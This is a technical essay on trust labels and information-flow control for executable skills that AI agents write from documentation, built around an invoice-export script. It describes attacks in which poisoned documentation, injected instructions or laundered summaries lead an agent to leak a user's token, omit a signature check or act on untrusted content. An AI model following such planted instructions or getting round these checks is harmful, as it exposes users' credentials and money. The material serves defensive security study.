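# Trust labels for executable skills that agents write from untrusted documentation

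## How agents turn documentation into code they run again

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file, fetching a web page or running a command, receives the result as text, and chooses again until it finishes the task. The model retains nothing between sessions, so developers let agents store procedures worth repeating, called skills. A skill is a package of code, instructions or both that an agent can load in later tasks. An executable skill contains code that a computer runs directly.

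Agents often write skills from documentation such as manuals, web pages with worked examples, and software project README files. Anyone who can edit that documentation can influence a program that will run later, perhaps hundreds of times, with access to the user's files and passwords. A system that stores such skills therefore needs a trust label for each one, which records where the skill came from and what it may do.

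*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks a skill into four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy (the steps themselves, in prose or code), a condition for when it has finished, and an interface with a name, parameters and return values. This definition separates skills from tools, which perform one fixed operation; from plans, which an agent makes for a single task and then discards; and from ordinary memories, which record what happened rather than how to act. A skill library is a collection of skills with a way to find the right one. Most of this research is recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) collected 124 papers on libraries that change as the agent works and on neighbouring topics, of which 103 date from the first five months of 2026 and only two from 2023.

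### Voyager's loop

One of those two, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), set the pattern for executable skills with an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, proposes a task suited to the player's inventory and surroundings. It then receives the task, a list of basic game commands and some earlier skills, and writes a JavaScript function. The researchers prompt it to make the function general enough to serve as a building block later.

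Running the function in the game produces two kinds of text feedback. The game reports obstacles, such as needing seven more ingots for an iron chestplate, and the code interpreter reports errors, such as trying to craft an "acacia axe", which Minecraft does not have. A separate instance of GPT-4 then acts as a critic. It uses the task and the player's current state to judge whether the program achieved the task and, if not, suggests what to change. GPT-4 revises the code and the cycle repeats. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task.

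When the critic reports success, the system adds the program to the library. A smaller model, GPT-3.5, writes a description of the program. The system converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to index the program. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The system embeds that suggestion together with the latest feedback from the game, then adds the five skills with the closest descriptions to GPT-4's prompt.

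The results are dated, but they explain why the design spread. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. Its progress levelled off without the library, and it found 73% fewer items without the critic. The stored programs also helped an agent that had not written them. AutoGPT had failed every trial of four unfamiliar tasks, but with Voyager's library it completed some trials of three of them.

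Voyager's critic checked only whether a task had succeeded, and it made mistakes, such as sometimes failing to recognise spider string as proof of having beaten a spider. Checking sources was unnecessary because the text that went into a skill came from the researchers' prompts, the game and the models themselves, not from pages written by outsiders.

Outside such a closed world, skills that a model writes from its own resources have done less well. Jiang and colleagues report results from SkillsBench, a benchmark of 86 automatically checked tasks. Human-curated skills raised the share of tasks agents completed by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the models generated for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points on average. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes the second result more cautiously, as no measurable benefit. Either way, developers have a reason to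 look for procedures that somebody has already written down.

### Packaged skills

A skill today is usually stored as a folder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and published it as an open standard that December. Under the Agent Skills *Specification*, the folder must contain a file named SKILL.md. This file opens with a short header that names the skill and describes what the skill does and when to use it, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and static files such as templates.

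An agent loads this material in stages because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. At startup, it loads the name and description of every skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). When a skill looks relevant, the agent reads all of SKILL.md, which the *Specification* recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only when it needs them for the task.

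A model may decide to run a skill's script without ever having read it. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents that includes a Python script for extracting form fields. Claude can run the script without loading it into its context, the text available to the model. This saves tokens and gives repeatable results.

The header has no dedicated field for a skill's origin, though a developer could record it in the free-form "metadata" field. Other optional fields cover the licence and technical requirements. An experimental field, "allowed-tools", lists tools the skill may use. Red Hat, the software company, described this field in March 2026 as a way to limit an agent's tools. The *Specification* describes the listed tools as "pre-approved to run", which reads more like advance permission than a ban on other tools, and adds that support varies between agents.

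Most packaged skills contain no code. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) classified published skills by their files and found executable assets in only 13.6%. Scripts appeared in 10.5% of skills, and libraries and whole applications made up the rest. Code labelling therefore matters for only a minority of skills, but in those a mistake can take effect without any model reading it.

### From document to skill

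Programs that turn documentation into callable code predate the SKILL.md format. *ToolFactory* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates tools from the documentation of web APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests services from another. Its benchmark contains 167 documents describing 744 endpoints, the addresses at which a service accepts requests. ToolFactory also fills gaps in a poor document using a store of tools it has already verified, so a tool may include information from documents other than the one it was generated from.

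A more regular method starts from an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of a service. In *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs* (2025), each generated function takes its name from an identifier in the specification and its arguments from the listed parameters. The specification's descriptions go into the docstring, the explanatory text at the head of the function, which a model later reads to decide how to call the function. The specification therefore shapes both the code that the computer runs and the text that guides the model.

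Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, lets a user turn documentation into a skill with one command, /learn. According to KOCPC's *Hermes Agent Introduces /learn Command* (2026), the developers announced it on 23 June 2026. The command accepts a folder, pasted notes, a workflow the agent has just carried out, or the address of a web page. Nous Research's *Skills System*, the product's documentation, gives an API quickstart page as an example. Instead of running a separate import program, /learn builds a prompt containing the house rules for skills, one of which forbids invented commands, and passes it to the agent as an ordinary request. The agent fetches the page with its web tool, writes the skill and saves it in a folder that can also hold helper scripts. If the user runs /learn again on the same topic, the agent merges the new material into the existing skill, which then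 has several sources.

Users of Hermes Agent can require approval for every skill the agent writes, but this setting is off by default. Hermes Agent does assign trust levels to skills that users install from outside.

*Anything2Skill* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a much closer record of sources. The system cuts each document into "evidence windows" and stores each passage with its headings, position and file path. A model lists the procedures it finds in a window, then in a separate step expands each one into a "skill contract" that states when to use the skill, when not to, the steps, the constraints and the expected output. If the window does not support a procedure, the model should return nothing. Each contract keeps an excerpt of its supporting text, and when the system combines overlapping drafts, the combined skill may cite only the evidence attached to those drafts. A contract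 is structured text for a model to follow, not a script, although Pan and colleagues call the resulting skills executable.

Anything2Skill produced 179 skills from 110 documents about GitHub's command-line program. An agent completed 64.7% of the test tasks with no added material, 76.5% with three passages retrieved from the documents, 82.3% with the skills alone, and 94.1% with both. These percentages match 11, 13, 14 and 16 successes out of 17, so the advantage of skills over passages may come from a single task. On another benchmark, about a program for handling tables, the agent did better with passages alone (95.4%) than with skills alone (92.0%), and again did best with both.

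All of these tests used honest documentation. The links from skill to excerpt let an auditor find the passage behind a bad step, which is more than most systems offer. But the links show only that the document supports the step, so a skill extracted faithfully from a false page meets the same requirement.

### An example: export_invoices.py

Suppose a user asks an agent to download the invoices that a company has to pay. The agent reads the quickstart page of a billing service and writes a script, export_invoices.py, for use every month. Its core might look like this:

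```python
SERVER = "https://api.billing.example"       # from the quickstart page

def export_invoices(folder, token):          # both from the user
    auth = {"Authorization": f"Bearer {token}"}
    for item in get(f"{SERVER}/invoices", headers=auth).json():
        number = int(item["number"])
        pdf = get(f"{SERVER}/invoices/{number}/pdf", headers=auth).content
        check_signature(pdf, item["signature"])   # stops on an altered file
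        (Path(folder) / f"{number}.pdf").write_bytes(pdf)
```

The server address comes from the page, while the folder and the token (a secret string that works like a password) come from the user.

In this example, the quickstart page is the *source text*, and *skill formation* is the step in which the model turns it into a stored script. If the user has no particular reason to trust the page, the system can mark the script with *taint* to show that untrusted content may have influenced it. A script written from an honest stranger's page is tainted too, because taint marks possible influence, not harm.

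The trust label has two parts. The *origin label* records which sources may have influenced the skill, here the page and the user's request. The *authority limit* records what the skill may do when it runs. The two can vary independently, so a script may have almost no permissions or full access to the machine, whether it comes from a doubtful source or a reputable company.

The easiest way to state an authority limit is as a list of *capabilities*, specific permissions without which an action is impossible. This script needs two, one for writing to the invoice folder and one for contacting the billing server. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents by keeping a separate store of capabilities for each session. A skill can declare the capabilities it needs in a *manifest*, a file that also identifies the skill. A *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what running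 code can reach, can then enforce the limit by blocking connections to any other server, whatever the script contains. Without a sandbox, Red Hat points out, a script runs with the agent's permissions, which are often the user's own.

Before anyone runs the script, *static analysis* can establish what its code could do, for example by listing the server addresses in it. The user might compare an address with the one in the company's contract and approve it. This approval would be an *endorsement*, a deliberate decision by a named party or check to treat tainted content as more trusted. If the page later turned out to be a forgery, *revocation* would withdraw that trust.

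A malicious page could give the script an attacker's server address, and the script would then send the user's token to that server every month. If the server forwarded each request to the real service and returned the real invoices, the user would get the right files and see no error. A sandbox that allowed only the real server would stop this, unless whoever configured it had copied the address from the same page. *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes an attack of the same general kind in a test by LAP, which runs a rival service. A poisoned document in a documentation registry led coding agents to add a non-existent package to users' projects.

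The page could also do damage by leaving something out. If its sample code has the right address but no signature check, and the agent's script follows the sample, someone who tampers with the stored invoices can change a bank account number. The script will then save the altered file for the company to pay. It still contacts only the permitted server and writes only to the permitted folder, and a scanner would find no malicious code in it. A careless author could omit the check as easily as a hostile one. Human programmers have the same trouble with informal sources. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) cites research from 2016 that found developers who relied on sites such as Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation.

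### The same advice as a note

Suppose the agent instead saves a *note*, which is prose for its own later use: "List the invoices at this address with the user's token, then download each PDF to the chosen folder." The note has no effect until a model reads it. A model reading it next month might use the wrong address, or it might check the address against another source and stop. It might also add the missing signature check, based on examples from elsewhere. The script would run with both errors, without giving a model this chance to catch them.

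The note is harder to confine, however. If the page had included an instruction to upload the agent's configuration file before every export, a model reading the note could follow it using any tool it had, even in a task unrelated to invoices. The note also has no list of operations to inspect. Jiang and colleagues write that prose skills leave room for interpretation and cannot be tested by conventional methods, while a code skill gives the same output for the same input. That consistency is a weaker assurance for a script like this one, because its input includes the server's replies, which can change.

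A packaged skill usually combines code with written instructions. Even if export_invoices.py is sound, the model also reads the SKILL.md beside it, and the description in that file's header enters every session. The script's printed output can also return to the model as text, and *Authority Is Not a String* lists such output among the channels open to injected instructions. Tightly restricting the script does not restrict what the model does after reading the surrounding prose.

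Labeling such skills raises two questions. Can a system justify a more exact label for the script than for the note, given that it can inspect the script's operations and restrict them from outside? What should change in the label of export_invoices.py after the script has passed its tests, or has run every month for a year without a reported problem?

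## Theory: what label a skill inherits from the text it was written from

Security researchers worked out the rules for such labels in the 1970s, when the US military wanted to run programs of differing reliability on one shared computer. Kenneth Biba's MITRE report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) deals with sabotage rather than the leaking of secrets. In one of its examples, which is close to the skill problem, an important logistics program calls a library subroutine to plan routes. If the subroutine is less protected against tampering than the program, an attacker can sabotage the program by altering the subroutine.

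### How labels combine

Biba gives each running program and each file an integrity level. Two levels, trusted and untrusted, are enough for most of what follows. Under the "strict integrity" policy, a program may read only files at its own level or higher, and may modify only files at its own level or lower. Executing a file counts as reading it, because the program takes its instructions from the file. A trusted program therefore cannot run an untrusted script.

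This policy puts many useful files out of reach. A second policy, the "low-water mark", lets a program read anything, but each read can lower the program's own level:

new level = min(old level, level of the file)

From then on, the program may modify only files at or below its new level. Biba proved that under either policy, no chain of reads and writes can carry information from a lower-level file into a higher-level one. Low-integrity input therefore cannot influence a high-integrity action.

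A year earlier, Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* had given the general rule for combining labels. Denning wrote about secrecy, with classes ordered from public to secret, but the same mathematics works for classes ordered from trusted to untrusted. If a program computes a result from inputs of classes A₁ to Aₙ, the result belongs to the class A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ, which is the lowest class at least as restrictive as every input's class. This class depends only on the classes of the inputs, not on how the program uses them, so a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted even if it had little effect.

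Labels can also be more detailed than two levels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a label is the set of people who could have written the data. Combining two labels means taking the union of the sets. If Ann or Bob could have edited one page and Bob or Carol another, a text derived from both pages has the label {Ann, Bob, Carol}.

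### The whole file takes the worst label

When a model writes a skill, each token it produces may depend on everything in its context, which holds the source text, the user's request, the developer's instructions and the results of any earlier tool calls. Denning's rule gives every token of the skill the combined class of all this material. The whole file therefore gets the origin label of the least trusted source, whether the model is writing Python or English. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats this as the only assumption available at present and describes tracking labels more precisely through a language model as an open problem.

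A less drastic approach would mark only what the model copied. In export_invoices.py, the system would mark the server address, which came from the quickstart page, and leave the rest of the file unmarked. This fails when the model rewords its source. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page tells an agent to include a confidential patient record in a memo, "rewrite it in polished analyst language" and avoid quoting it. The memo then contains the record's information without repeating any string from it.

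Omissions are harder still. If the script lacks the signature check because the page's sample code did, the page has changed what the script does, but the script contains no line that a system could mark. Denning's account of "implicit flow" explains why. Suppose b starts as 1 and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b is still 1 afterwards, an observer knows that a was not 0. Information has passed from a to b although the program assigned nothing. In the invoice example, the page's content corresponds to a, and the missing check corresponds to the assignment that did not happen.

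Denning describes a machine, designed by Fenton, that catches such flows in ordinary programs by keeping a label for the program's current position as well as for its data. When the program enters a branch that depends on a secret value, everything it writes inside that branch must respect the secret value's class. A language model has no visible branches, so the label of its entire context has to be used instead. A label on the whole file records that the page may have influenced any part of it, including the missing check.

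Cai and colleagues try to recover some precision after the agent has run. Their tool, NeuroTaint, searches the agent's logs for passages with similar meaning. If it finds none, it replaces a suspect source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have taken the same action. On the researchers' own 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928, where 1 would mean no missed flows and no false alarms. A baseline built on Costa and colleagues' labelling system scored 0.522.

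An investigator could apply the same idea to a skill by having the model write export_invoices.py again without the quickstart page. If the new version included the signature check, the page would be the likely reason the original lacked it. But the investigator must already suspect that something is missing, and a model's output varies between runs. Finding no difference in a few attempts would be weak grounds for removing the taint.

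### Origin and effects

So far the script and the note have the same label. They differ in how well a system can limit what they do, so the label has a second part.

Dorothy and Peter Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes an early method for proving that a program cannot make supposedly non-confidential results depend on confidential input. The method was simple enough to build into most compilers of the time. The proof concerns what the program can do, so it holds whoever wrote the program. A sandbox gives a similar assurance by other means. If a correctly working sandbox grants a script the capabilities C, the script's direct effects stay within C even if an attacker wrote every line.

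A note acts only through the model that reads it. Without further restrictions, the best general bound on its effects is therefore everything that any agent reading it is allowed to do. For the invoice task, the labels would look like this:

| | Possible influences | Limit on effects |
|---|---|---|
| export_invoices.py | user, quickstart page | write to the invoice folder, contact the billing server |
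| The note | user, quickstart page | all permissions of every agent session that loads it |

The advantage depends partly on how people run agents. A developer could have the model read the note in a separate session with only the same two capabilities, and the outer limits would then match. Code would still have a smaller advantage, because an analyst can examine its operations and may find that it uses less than its permissions allow. A script loses even that advantage if it passes text to a model or downloads and runs more code, because its own text is then not enough to determine its effects.

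The narrower limit applies only to the script. The SKILL.md file beside it needs the note's label, because text in a metadata file can override an agent's decisions as effectively as code can (*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, 2026).

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) builds a similar separation into its approval rules. A valid signature does not make a skill trusted, just as a vendor's signature does not make a program free of malware. Until someone has verified the skill, a person must approve every irreversible call. After verification, a person must approve only calls that need capabilities outside the verified manifest.

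Neither half of the label establishes that a skill is correct, since the script without its signature check obeys both of its limits. Biba's theory has the same gap. It explicitly assumes that somebody outside the system has already found the program to behave properly, and aims to keep it that way. Nobody has established this for a script that an agent has just written from a web page.

### Labels within a session

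FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies these rules to a running agent. Its central part, the planner, keeps the conversation and passes it to the model. It also keeps a label for the context that combines the labels of all messages so far. The model's output inherits that label. Before a consequential tool call, such as sending an email, a fixed program checks the label and blocks the call if the context that produced it is untrusted.

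An agent that had just read the quickstart page would thus be in an untrusted context and could not make consequential tool calls. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planner sees only a variable's name but can pass its contents to another tool. This works for a request such as forwarding three emails to a colleague, because the agent can choose the right tool calls without reading the emails.

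Writing a script from documentation is different because a model has to read the text. FIDES can give that job to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, which the label also records. A yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted page gives an attacker control over only one bit, and a policy may accept that. This is a limited form of endorsement. But a complete script is text of unrestricted length, so it remains untrusted.

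A developer could still use the method for parts of a skill. If the planner already had enough information about the billing service, it could write the script itself and use the quarantined model only to identify which of four listed login methods the page describes. The page would then control only that choice, which is two bits of information. This would help less if the planner started with less information about the service.

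FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with attacks hidden in tool results, when its policies were switched on. Using OpenAI's o1, it also completed 16% more tasks on average than a basic planner under the same kind of enforcement. Its formal guarantee covers direct flows of data, but not what an attacker might learn from the order in which the agent calls its tools.

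FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which follows the same threat model, also treats the tools' implementations as trusted. Stored skills do not fit this assumption well, because a script that an agent writes from an untrusted web page becomes one of its tools in later sessions. The mathematics of FIDES could accommodate this, because it allows a label on each tool description and adds that label to every response from the model. But agents load the descriptions of all their skills at startup, so one tainted description would make every later session untrusted from its first response.

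To prevent that, a trusted person could write the description, or the system could hide the model's version. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) does something similar for stored results. It keeps each result's contents and security label in a store and shows later planners only trusted metadata. When a later task uses a result, the system also retrieves its label.

### Labels that outlast a session

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires taint marks to survive from one session to the next. Writing "unverified" at the top of a skill is a poor way to meet this requirement because, as *Silence Is Endorsement* points out, a model rewriting a text can keep a claim but weaken or drop the warning attached to it. The label must be stored outside the text, where the model cannot edit it.

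Signatures alone do not solve the problem either. If an agent summarises a malicious page and signs the summary, the signature is genuine. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, therefore record what each stored entry came from as well as who wrote it. Their system, MemLineage, draws a link to each new entry from every earlier entry that was in the model's context. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the earlier entry influenced the new one. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry c takes the worst level among its strongly linked parents p:

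level(c) = max { level(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

A link counts only if it is above the threshold τ. If every link in a chain counts, an entry that descends from an external page can never return to a trusted level. Before a sensitive action, a gate looks up the trust levels of the entries that justify the action. It can then block the action, ask the user, or replace a doubtful value with one from a trusted source.

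In a test of three attacks on stored memory, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. The attacker's behaviour was scripted, so the test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how it would fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

MemLineage's weak point is its weights, because it labels a new entry trusted if no link exceeds the threshold. An attacker who gets the model that assigns the weights to score every link low can therefore have an entry labeled trusted despite its untrusted sources. A long chain can also lose the untrusted label without an attacker. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% at each step, so the fifth link has a weight of about 0.22 and would fall below a threshold of 0.3. MemLineage also has a setting that gives every link a weight of 1, which amounts to Denning's rule. This setting is safer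 for executable skills, because a weight that reflects how much of a page reappears in a script would be lowest when the page influences the script by leaving something out.

### Two strict rules for raising trust

If trust labels could only fall, an agent could never act on anything it learned from outside sources. Two designs from 2026 let labels rise again, but only under narrow conditions.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), the system sets an item's authority when it stores the item, based on the channel it came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool may drive actions, the agent's own notes may inform the agent, and untrusted content may do neither. Anything derived from untrusted content inherits its untrusted status, however harmless the new wording looks. That status can change only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm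 the value that matters, such as a payment recipient, or if the user authorises the specific action with a single-use token that covers the tool, the value and the amount.

Louck's rule is meant to stop "laundering", in which an attacker makes untrusted content look trusted. The agent may summarise the content in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may plant several copies to suggest agreement. In tests with eight models, these methods succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended agent, 47% of the time against a defence modelled on MemLineage, and never against Louck's system. A stricter version of the MemLineage-style defence, which blocked any content whose origin was unclear, stopped the attacks that used summaries but still let through 74% of those that used a trusted tool's output.

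The zero follows largely from the design, because the decision depends on a fixed rule and not on the models. Louck also checked the rule by computer in a small formal model, covering all 3,270 reachable states, and gave an argument that extends the result to any number of stored items. Both the design and the proof assume that labels are correct at the point of entry, and a label will be wrong from the start if an attacker controls a channel the system treats as trusted.

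*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats content as trusted only if the user typed it or somebody confirmed it after seeing it verbatim. The agent receives untrusted content as a sealed reference that it can pass around but not read. A confirmation gate, operated by the user or another model, can open the reference after displaying the value, its source and the user's original instruction.

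Two theorems, proved in the proof-checking language Lean, describe what this guarantees. The first is that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value endorsed, character for character, for that tool. The second is that if two runs have the same user input and the same displays, with all other conditions equal, the agent behaves identically in both, even if the hidden content differs.

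For export_invoices.py, Louck's rule would require two independent sources to support the server address, perhaps the company's supplier register and the billing company's own registry. Otherwise the user would have to authorise each export. Under PerMIT, someone would have to approve the page's text before the agent could read it. If the developer had classed running code as a sensitive operation, someone would also have to approve the finished script. The agent could then run the script every month without asking, because an approval lasts. An approval covers the exact text and the tool but isn't limited to a particular task, purpose or time, so the agent could also run the script in a job that the user never had in mind.

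Both rules deal well with a false server address, which people can look up or inspect, but do little about the missing signature check. Two registries have no value to confirm, and a gate that displays the script shows nothing visibly wrong. Jiang, Bai and colleagues say that trust in their system means provenance and authorisation, not factual correctness. PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that an entry confirmed by enough users becomes available to others without further review. If several people overlooked the same missing line, their approvals would still count as separate endorsements.

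Text from trusted sources can also go missing. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) finds that when an agent shortens a long conversation, checking origins still lets through a record that is missing one of the user's messages. Suppose the user had said to reject invoices with a bad signature, and the agent dropped that message before it wrote the script. Everything left in the context would be labeled accurately, but the script would lack the signature check.

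### When everything becomes tainted

The usual objection to these rules is that taint spreads until the labels are useless. In a 1977 MITRE report, Biba considered a policy that lowers both programs and files to the level of whatever influences them, and concluded that careless behaviour would leave everything at the lowest level. Agents reach that point quickly because almost every task involves reading something from outside.

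Girrens and Wang found that, with integrity and secrecy labels enforced, attacks on SPA succeeded in none of the AgentDojo tasks and in 0.2% of those in a version with several linked requests. But the agent completed only 29.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 53.0% when the labels were off, and 35.3% of tasks in the linked version, compared with 62.5%. The main reason was that many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on information from an untrusted source, which the rule forbids.

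Better evidence about a source could arguably justify a narrower label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed API documentation from an authenticated maintainer might qualify. It adds that a signature establishes where a document came from, not that the document is safe or correct, so relaxing the label requires an explicit policy and continued checks while the agent runs.

For the billing service, a signature would change the origin label from "anyone who could edit this page" to "the billing company". That would rule out a forged quickstart page with an attacker's server address, but it would not help if the company's own writer had forgotten the signature check. It would also not help if the agent had read an unsigned forum post earlier in the same session, because the script would inherit the post's label as well. To benefit from signed documentation, a system would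 have to write each skill in a fresh context that contained nothing else from outside.

The two-part label leaves the taint in place but lets a tainted script do a limited job. export_invoices.py can fetch files every month within its two capabilities, and the system needs a further decision only when something important is about to depend on those files. This only postpones the problem, as becomes clear when one skill uses another.

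### A skill that calls two others

Suppose the user now wants the whole process automated. The agent writes month_end.py, which calls export_invoices.py to download the invoices and then pays them by calling pay_invoices.py, a script from the company's finance team.

| Skill | Possible influences | Its own capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| export_invoices.py | user, quickstart page | write to the invoice folder, contact the billing server |
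| pay_invoices.py | finance team | read the invoice folder, order payments from the bank |
| month_end.py | user | none |

Under Denning's rule, the label for a run of month_end.py is the union of all three sets of origins: the user, the finance team and the quickstart page. The quickstart page is untrusted, so the run is untrusted, even though the text of month_end.py came only from the user's request. The system should recompute this label whenever one of the called scripts changes.

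A skill also gains the authority of the scripts it calls. month_end.py has no capabilities of its own, but it can use all four capabilities of the two scripts it calls. Combining them creates a danger that neither script posed separately. The exporter could save a forged invoice but had no access to the bank, and the payment script could order payments but never contacted the billing server. Together they give anyone who can alter a stored invoice a way to get at the company's money, so the missing signature check can now lead to a payment to the wrong account.

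Biba's rules would stop this. A program may invoke only programs at its own level or lower, so an untrusted program cannot invoke a trusted one. Under the low-water-mark policy, running the exporter would lower month_end.py to untrusted, and month_end.py could then no longer call the payment script. The MITRE report treats an ordinary function call as two invocations, one to start the function and one to return, so the caller and the function must be at the same level to invoke each other. A library that mixed trusted and untrusted skills would therefore split into groups that could not call each other.

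A more practical design restricts what passes between the skills. When month_end.py calls another script, that script should run with only the capabilities that its own limit allows and the caller passes on. The finance team could also restrict the bank capability to payments to accounts on an approved supplier list. A payment to a forged account number would then fail at the bank call, whichever script had let the number through. month_end.py would keep its untrusted origin label, but its reachable authority would shrink from paying anyone to paying only approved suppliers.

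## Program analysis: what can be established about a skill's code

An outside restriction, such as the list of approved suppliers, works regardless of what a script contains, but examining the script can add detail. The standard technique is taint analysis, which follows values through a program from *sources*, where outside data enters, to *sinks*, the operations where that data could do damage. An analyst writes a rule for each sink, and the tool reports every path on which a value could break that rule.

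### Following values through export_invoices.py

The script's three sinks are two network requests and a file write. It reads no local files, so a rule against sending private files over the network would not block anything it does.

The first line sets `SERVER` to a fixed address. The user supplies the folder and the token, and the token is secret. The script puts the token into a header called `auth`, so `auth` is secret too, and the first `get` sends `auth` to `SERVER`. A sensible rule is that a secret may go only to a server that a trusted person has approved. The script breaks this rule until a trusted person approves the address.

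The server's reply is a new source of untrusted data, so `number` is untrusted too. But `int()` either returns a whole number or stops the script, so the server cannot put a folder name in `number`. Without the conversion, the reply "../../contracts/lease" could make the script overwrite lease.pdf in another folder. Analysts call a step like the `int()` conversion a sanitiser. `check_signature` does a similar job for the PDF, because the script continues only if the signature matches.

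| Sink | What reaches it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both network requests | `SERVER`, the user's token and, in the second request, `number` | The token may go only to an approved server |
| File write: location | the user's folder, `number` | The file must stay inside the chosen folder |
| File write: contents | the PDF from the server | The signature check must come first |

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) automates such checks for the short Python programs that some agents write as plans. One example program reads a chat channel, has a model extract Bob's email address from the messages, and sends a message to that address. The tool ranks each value by origin and combines ranks by Denning's rule. The email address came from a model that had read untrusted messages, so using it breaks the rule that recipients must be trusted. The tool rejects the program before any of it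 runs.

By default, CaMeLoT treats text written directly in the program as trusted. This would be wrong for export_invoices.py, because the value of `SERVER` is written in the program but came from the quickstart page, so the analyser would accept an attacker's address. In a script that an agent wrote from untrusted documentation, every constant has to start with the label of the whole file.

With that correction, the analysis shows that a single constant determines where the token goes, whoever wrote the script. The user can therefore deal with the risk of a stolen token by checking only that address. The analysis still cannot establish which constants the page supplied.

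### What taint analysis misses

Suppose the billing service returns invoices fifty at a time and the quickstart page does not mention it. The script saves the first fifty and finishes normally. The company misses the rest, even though no value went where it shouldn't. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) describes the same limit in defences that track information flow, because they check where data came from but not whether it is correct.

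A missing signature check is easier to catch, provided somebody has written a rule that requires the check. CaMeLoT accepts rules about the order of events, written in temporal logic. For the invoice script, such a rule might be:

AG(call_write ⇒ check_called)

AG means "at every point on every possible path", so the script may write a file only if it has already called `check_signature`. A version that writes the file without the check would break this rule. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules of this general kind on plans for handling security alerts, with one deliberately unsafe plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans. A simplified version of CaMeL, the system CaMeLoT extends, caught one, but the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

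Whoever writes such a rule has to know that the invoices carry signatures, which the quickstart page left out. The rule above would also pass a script that checked only the first invoice, because CaMeLoT records that a call has happened and keeps that record for the rest of the run.

A script can run code that is not in its file. If it downloads text and runs it as Python, the analyser can only reject the script or assume that it might do anything. Scripts also call library functions such as `get`. If the billing server redirects a request to another address, the library's code determines whether the token is sent there too. An analyser therefore needs the code of every library the script uses, or an accurate summary of it, and its findings hold only for the library versions it covered.

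The prose in SKILL.md is also out of reach, because the agent follows it with its own tools and not through the Python file.

### Why no analyser can be exact

Program analysis has a mathematical limit even when all the code is available. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if a question about a program's behaviour has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no analyser can answer it correctly for all programs.

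No analyser can determine, for every script, whether it ever sends the token to an outsider. For any calculation P that sends nothing, we can write a script that runs P and then sends the token to an outsider. This script leaks the token if and only if P finishes. A perfect analyser could therefore determine whether any such calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every calculation.

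An analyser can still be reliable if it errs in only one direction. A *sound* analysis reports every leak that could happen, but also raises some false alarms. It would report a leak in the script above because it would assume that P might finish. The result is an upper bound on what the script can do.

A restricted language makes useful bounds easier to compute. CaMeLoT works on a subset of Python without arbitrary `while` loops, and treats each remaining loop as if it could run any number of times. This includes some runs that could never happen, so the tool may reject a safe program.

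Such restrictions exclude much ordinary code. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's subset does not let programs define functions. Somebody would have to rewrite export_invoices.py as a plain sequence of statements before CaMeL could run it. Lifting the restriction would take a lot of computation, because precise analysis of programs that pass functions around can take exponential time.

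### CaMeL assumes a trusted program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks values while a program runs. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A "quarantined" model, like the one in FIDES, reads untrusted text when the program calls it and returns a value such as a name or a date.

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and attaches two records to every value, *Sources* (where the value came from) and *Readers* (who may see it). Before each tool call, a policy written as a small Python function checks the records of the arguments and allows or blocks the call. For example, one policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

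If the user's request contains the billing server's address and the folder, every constant in the program comes from the user or from a model that has read only that request. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can change a value that the quarantined model extracts, but cannot add a step to the program.

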